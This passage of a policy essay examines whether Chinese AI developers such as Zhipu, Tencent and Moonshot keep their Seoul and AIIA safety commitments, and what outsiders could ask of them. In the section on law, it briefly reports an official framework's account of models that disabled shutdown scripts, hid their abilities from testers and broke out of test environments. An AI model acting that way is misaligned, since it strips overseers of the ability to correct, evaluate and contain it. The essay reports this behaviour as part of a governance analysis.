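| ByteDance | No | Through a subsidiary | New safety department | Effect on releases unclear |
| Moonshot | No | No | Reduced cyber capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Covers one model |

The table offers no evidence that Seoul signatories behave better. If anything, the strongest entry belongs to Tencent, which did not sign. The effect of the AIIA commitments is harder to judge because Moonshot is the only developer in the table with no link to them.

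### Other explanations

Stronger models explain Zhipu's change of behaviour better than its signature does. The pledges Zhipu had signed were the same in June and August, but GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, and Zhipu gave this as its reason for waiting. Open models were also catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025.

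A defender of the Seoul commitments could reply that they require action only when a model becomes dangerous, so a signatory would do little until its models reached that point. This is a reasonable defence of the delay, but it does not explain why Zhipu had still published no threshold, or why Tencent and Moonshot also took precautions without having signed.

Chinese officials may have played a part. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. On 13 August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy under which basic models would remain open, frontier models would face a security review, and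 the most sensitive would stay in China. A company that expected such a review would have good reason to show that it could run its own.

Officials were also paying some attention to misuse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. The Commerce Ministry's reported concern was foreign access, which is a separate issue from safety.

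Foreign pressure was growing at the same time. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, about four weeks before Zhipu announced the delay. That month the American government accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations, which restrict exports to a company, would be "on the table". These threats were about copying, so safety measures would not have addressed them directly, but the threats may still have made Chinese developers keener to look responsible abroad.

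Customers are the least documented influence, and they could make developers either more or less cautious. Large firms may prefer a supplier that publishes its tests. But weaker safeguards can also attract customers. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, it used GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American models had hindered its work, according to Axios. Zhipu may also have had commercial reasons for the delay, since anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 in the meantime had to use Zhipu's service. The warning about the model's hacking skills also gave the company good publicity.

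All these pressures built up within a few months, on fewer than ten companies, so the cases can't show how much each contributed. The companies also chose whether to sign, and all three that signed the Seoul text signed the AIIA text as well. Their behavior before signing offers little basis for comparison, because earlier models posed less of the danger that these measures address.

Better evidence could come from former staff describing how a pledge affected a particular decision. It could also come from a signatory publishing a threshold and then holding back a model that crossed it, while a competitor without a pledge released a similar one. For now, the clearest effect of signing in China is that AIIA signatories made disclosures to CAICT. But CAICT's request may have mattered more than the signature, because it came from a ministry's think tank.

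## What should people outside the companies ask for?

People who want Chinese developers to handle severe risks better could ask for more signatures on the Seoul commitments, a stronger domestic pledge, published safety frameworks, or legal requirements. They can ask for more than one, but few outsiders have a Chinese developer's attention, so what they ask for first matters. A published framework is the easiest to check from abroad. Developers are probably most likely to act on what their own government requires.

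### More signatures on the Seoul commitments

Singer made the main case for signatures two weeks before the Paris summit. The American and Chinese governments had by then agreed on little about frontier AI, apart from a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should make decisions on using nuclear weapons. Singer thought companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. He also thought the Seoul commitments would be of limited use without firms from China, one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

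Singer expected more Chinese firms to sign because China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before it joins the international one. For instance, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from the first AI summit in 2023. On this reading, the AIIA commitments were a step towards signing the Seoul commitments. The prediction came partly true. MiniMax and 01.AI signed before the Paris summit, but none of the larger firms did, and no Chinese firm appears to have joined since.

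A company can sign, publish nothing and still get credit for signing. Zhipu did roughly this, and more signatures on the same terms could make it normal. This is mainly an objection to collecting signatures alone, and Singer hoped that firms would also publish frameworks. The British government could address this by listing a new company as a signatory only once its framework is public. To be fair to Chinese firms, it would have to apply the same rule to existing signatories without a framework, such as Mistral.

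### A stronger domestic pledge

Supporters of the domestic route can point out that a ministry backs the AIIA text and that companies responded when CAICT asked them to report. Singer adds that governance ideas last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. A developer can strengthen its AIIA pledge without appearing to give in to foreign pressure.

The AIIA text has no thresholds, and outsiders can't easily check compliance. CAICT, which has already helped revise the text once, could fix both weaknesses. The next revision could define a "realistic safety risk baseline" as a test result that would stop a release. CAICT could also publish each company's disclosures under the company's name.

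A more basic objection is that "safety" in Chinese policy also means political control. Alex Colville made this argument in 2025 for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. His main evidence is a set of standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under these standards, developers should red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. The questions must cover 31 risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. The democratisation of Taiwan is an example in one set of sample questions.

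Ten of the seventeen AIIA signatories had input into these standards, so Colville thinks the standards are a fair guide to what the companies meant by safety when they signed. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised the government.

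Colville's evidence casts most doubt on the AIIA pledge to red-team models, because a developer might claim to have kept it by asking its models the political questions that the regulator already requires. The pledges to set baselines and disclose safety measures have the same problem. Political control matters much less for the pledges about data security and infrastructure, or for research into AI agents that escape control. Even the red-teaming pledge can't be only political, since it mentions performance in healthcare, finance and law.

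The Seoul text can have the same problem, because it lets each developer define severe risks and invites input from the developer's home government. Whichever text they cite, people making a request should therefore name a specific risk, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than ask for "safety" in general.

### Published frameworks and system cards

Others would ignore the signatures and ask every leading developer for a safety framework, plus a system card with each major model. A framework commits the developer to a rule before it knows the test results, whereas with only a card, the developer can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing them.

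Chinese developers could build on existing frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute compares with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies decide whether to develop or release a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. But most published frameworks come from companies that keep their best models closed, so copying one would not be enough for a developer that publishes weights.

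A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a downloaded copy, so Zhipu's twelve-hour rollback can only apply to copies Zhipu controls. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, acknowledges in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that developers can't fix every copy.

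A useful framework for open weights would therefore need some things that a framework for a closed model can do without:

- Tests that assume the safeguards are gone. The developer should train the refusals out of a copy of the model, give it good tools and measure what it can do.
- A margin below the risk threshold, because users will keep improving the model with new tools and further training after its release.
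- A separate decision on publishing the weights, with named results that would delay or prevent it. Staged release gives the developer time to make this decision, but a fixed delay is no substitute for it.
- Precautions that are hard to undo, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.
- A plan for dangerous abilities that come to light after release. The developer can't recall the model, but it can warn the people most exposed and hold back the weights of its successor.

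This need not mean closing every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer bases each release decision on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. Most Chinese models could presumably stay open under this system. But the context includes what is already available, so a developer can argue that its weights add little risk because a rival has published something similar, and the rival can use the same argument next time.

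Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, makes the most direct case against holding weights back. In an internal memo from July 2026, he argued that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that real security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. Bloomberg saw the memo, and *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) summarises it. Tang wrote the memo shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing might limit foreign access, so he may have been addressing his own government as much as foreign critics.

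Tang is partly right, since open weights let CAISI test GLM-5.2 closely and helped Hugging Face investigate its breach. But openness works less well for AI models than for ordinary software, whose users usually want fixes for flaws. Someone using a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version. Zhipu seems to accept that openness has limits, since it held back GLM-5.3's weights a month after the memo. Tang's argument is also a good reason to publish a framework, because outsiders can't provide much oversight if they don't know what Zhipu tests for or what results would worry it.

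### Law and agreements between states

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said regulation would have to accompany them. A law could bind companies that haven't signed, and a developer could not drop it when a competitor moved ahead.

China does not yet have a national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive one. Wang also promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. In the remarks Caixin reports, he gave no date and did not make clear whether the law will deal with catastrophic risks. Scholars are already trying to influence the law, and a team at Zhejiang University published a proposed text in October.

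Framework 3.0, which TC260 issued in September 2026, is the best available guide to official thinking about these risks. It is non-binding guidance and calls promoting innovation the top priority, but its discussion of loss of control is surprisingly concrete. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also calls for research on shared principles for catastrophic AI risks, and includes safety guidelines for model developers and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

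TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator whose standards Colville criticised. The regulator still cares about political content, but Colville's account of its priorities now looks incomplete.

If asked for law, Beijing may produce rules about something else, such as political content or foreign access to Chinese models, which is a reason to make specific proposals while officials are still drafting. For example, the law could require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous-capability tests to a regulator before publishing weights. Foreigners have little standing to propose this, so it would have to come from Chinese scholars or institutes.

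Agreements between states have moved faster since Singer wrote, but they barely address what developers do. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two governments also planned further AI talks for November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

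Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised hopes of something closer to the Seoul commitments. He expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he announced afterwards was narrower. The leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

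The Chinese account is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the military agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). On the same day, Trump told other leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

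A treaty on testing before release therefore looks unlikely soon, and Singer's case for temporary arrangements between companies is still somewhat persuasive. The dialogue could be useful if officials exchange testing methods, because developers in both countries might then run comparable tests. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Who can ask, and what will they listen to?

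The best recent account of how Chinese developers think about safety is *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026), by visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin says frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. They follow government rules and already find them burdensome.

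Graylin relies on private conversations with mostly unnamed people, but his account fits the companies' record, since they did better on CAICT's request than on the Seoul deadline. It does not explain why Tencent and Moonshot took precautions that no known rule required. Still, it suggests that developers are more likely to act on a request from CAICT or a regulator. Outsiders may do better to persuade those bodies, or to work with a Chinese organisation such as Concordia AI, than to write to developers directly.

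The choice of risk matters too. Graylin thinks proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to succeed with Chinese regulators, and that proposals about criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have a better chance. But Paul Triolo, who also attended, called Xi's comments on safety at the conference groundbreaking and thought Chinese institutions were starting to take loss of control and national security risks more seriously. Framework 3.0, published two months later, supports Triolo's view of official thinking. Graylin may still be right about the labs, so misuse is probably the safer place to start with a company.

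Foreign customers have influence over Chinese labs. Graylin reports that most of these labs earn little at home from text models and that foreign demand now drives their growth. A large customer could ask for test results before signing a contract. Users who download free weights have less influence, because the developer loses no income if they stop using the model.

Outside testers could help check the answers. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but he found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. The lab also builds models that compete with theirs. Several people at the conference told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear safety. Such a standard could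 let Chinese and foreign testers accept each other's results without trusting each other's governments.

American trade restrictions make this harder. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so American organisations need a licence to send it many kinds of software and technology. The listing does not forbid talking to Zhipu, and the rules generally exempt published research. But a cautious university or non-profit may avoid a listed company, especially if the work involves unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities.

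Graylin says that export controls and listings are now the main Chinese grievance, and that removal from the lists was the most common request he heard, though he does not report that the listings have stopped people talking. Some of his contacts also argued that limits on computing power undermine safety by leaving labs with less for testing. This argument is convenient for them, since a lab with more chips might use them to train bigger models, but foreigners who ask for tests that need a lot of computing power should expect to hear it.

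### A sample request to Zhipu

Zhipu is a good company to start with. It owes the public a framework under the Seoul commitments and, by its own account, already has an internal "unacceptable-risk" threshold. A request could begin by asking Zhipu to publish that threshold. It might read:

> Before releasing the weights of your next flagship model, please publish a short framework for cyber misuse, in Chinese and English. It should state which hacking abilities you would consider unacceptable in an open model and how you test for them with refusals removed. It should also say which results would delay the release, and who decides. With each flagship model, please publish a summary of the results, including what outside testers found.

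Cyber misuse is the best risk to start with because it was Zhipu's own reason for delaying GLM-5.3's weights, and because Graylin thinks Chinese officials will discuss it. Biological risks could follow in a later version.

A few of Zhipu's paying customers abroad could make the request together with a Chinese safety organisation and send a copy to CAICT. The customers would give Zhipu a commercial reason to answer, and the Chinese organisation could discuss the details in person. The group should rely on published test methods, so that American participants have less reason to worry about export rules.

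Zhipu might reply, as it has before, that the field is changing too fast, but it could put a date on the framework and revise it later. It might also worry that publishing thresholds would help attackers, but a threshold can describe a dangerous ability without explaining how to use it.

The request would succeed if, within a year, Zhipu published the threshold and released at least one flagship model with test results to compare against it. Zhipu would not need to withhold any model, since one comfortably below the threshold could be released on time. Outside testers could then repeat some of the tests on the published weights.

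A system card like Tencent's, which gives results but no threshold, would be a partial success. A statement of principles would be a failure, and so would another two-week delay with no published findings. If Beijing barred Zhipu from publishing its best weights in the meantime, the framework could still cover the hosted model, but outsiders would have to judge the framework by what Zhipu did on its own service.
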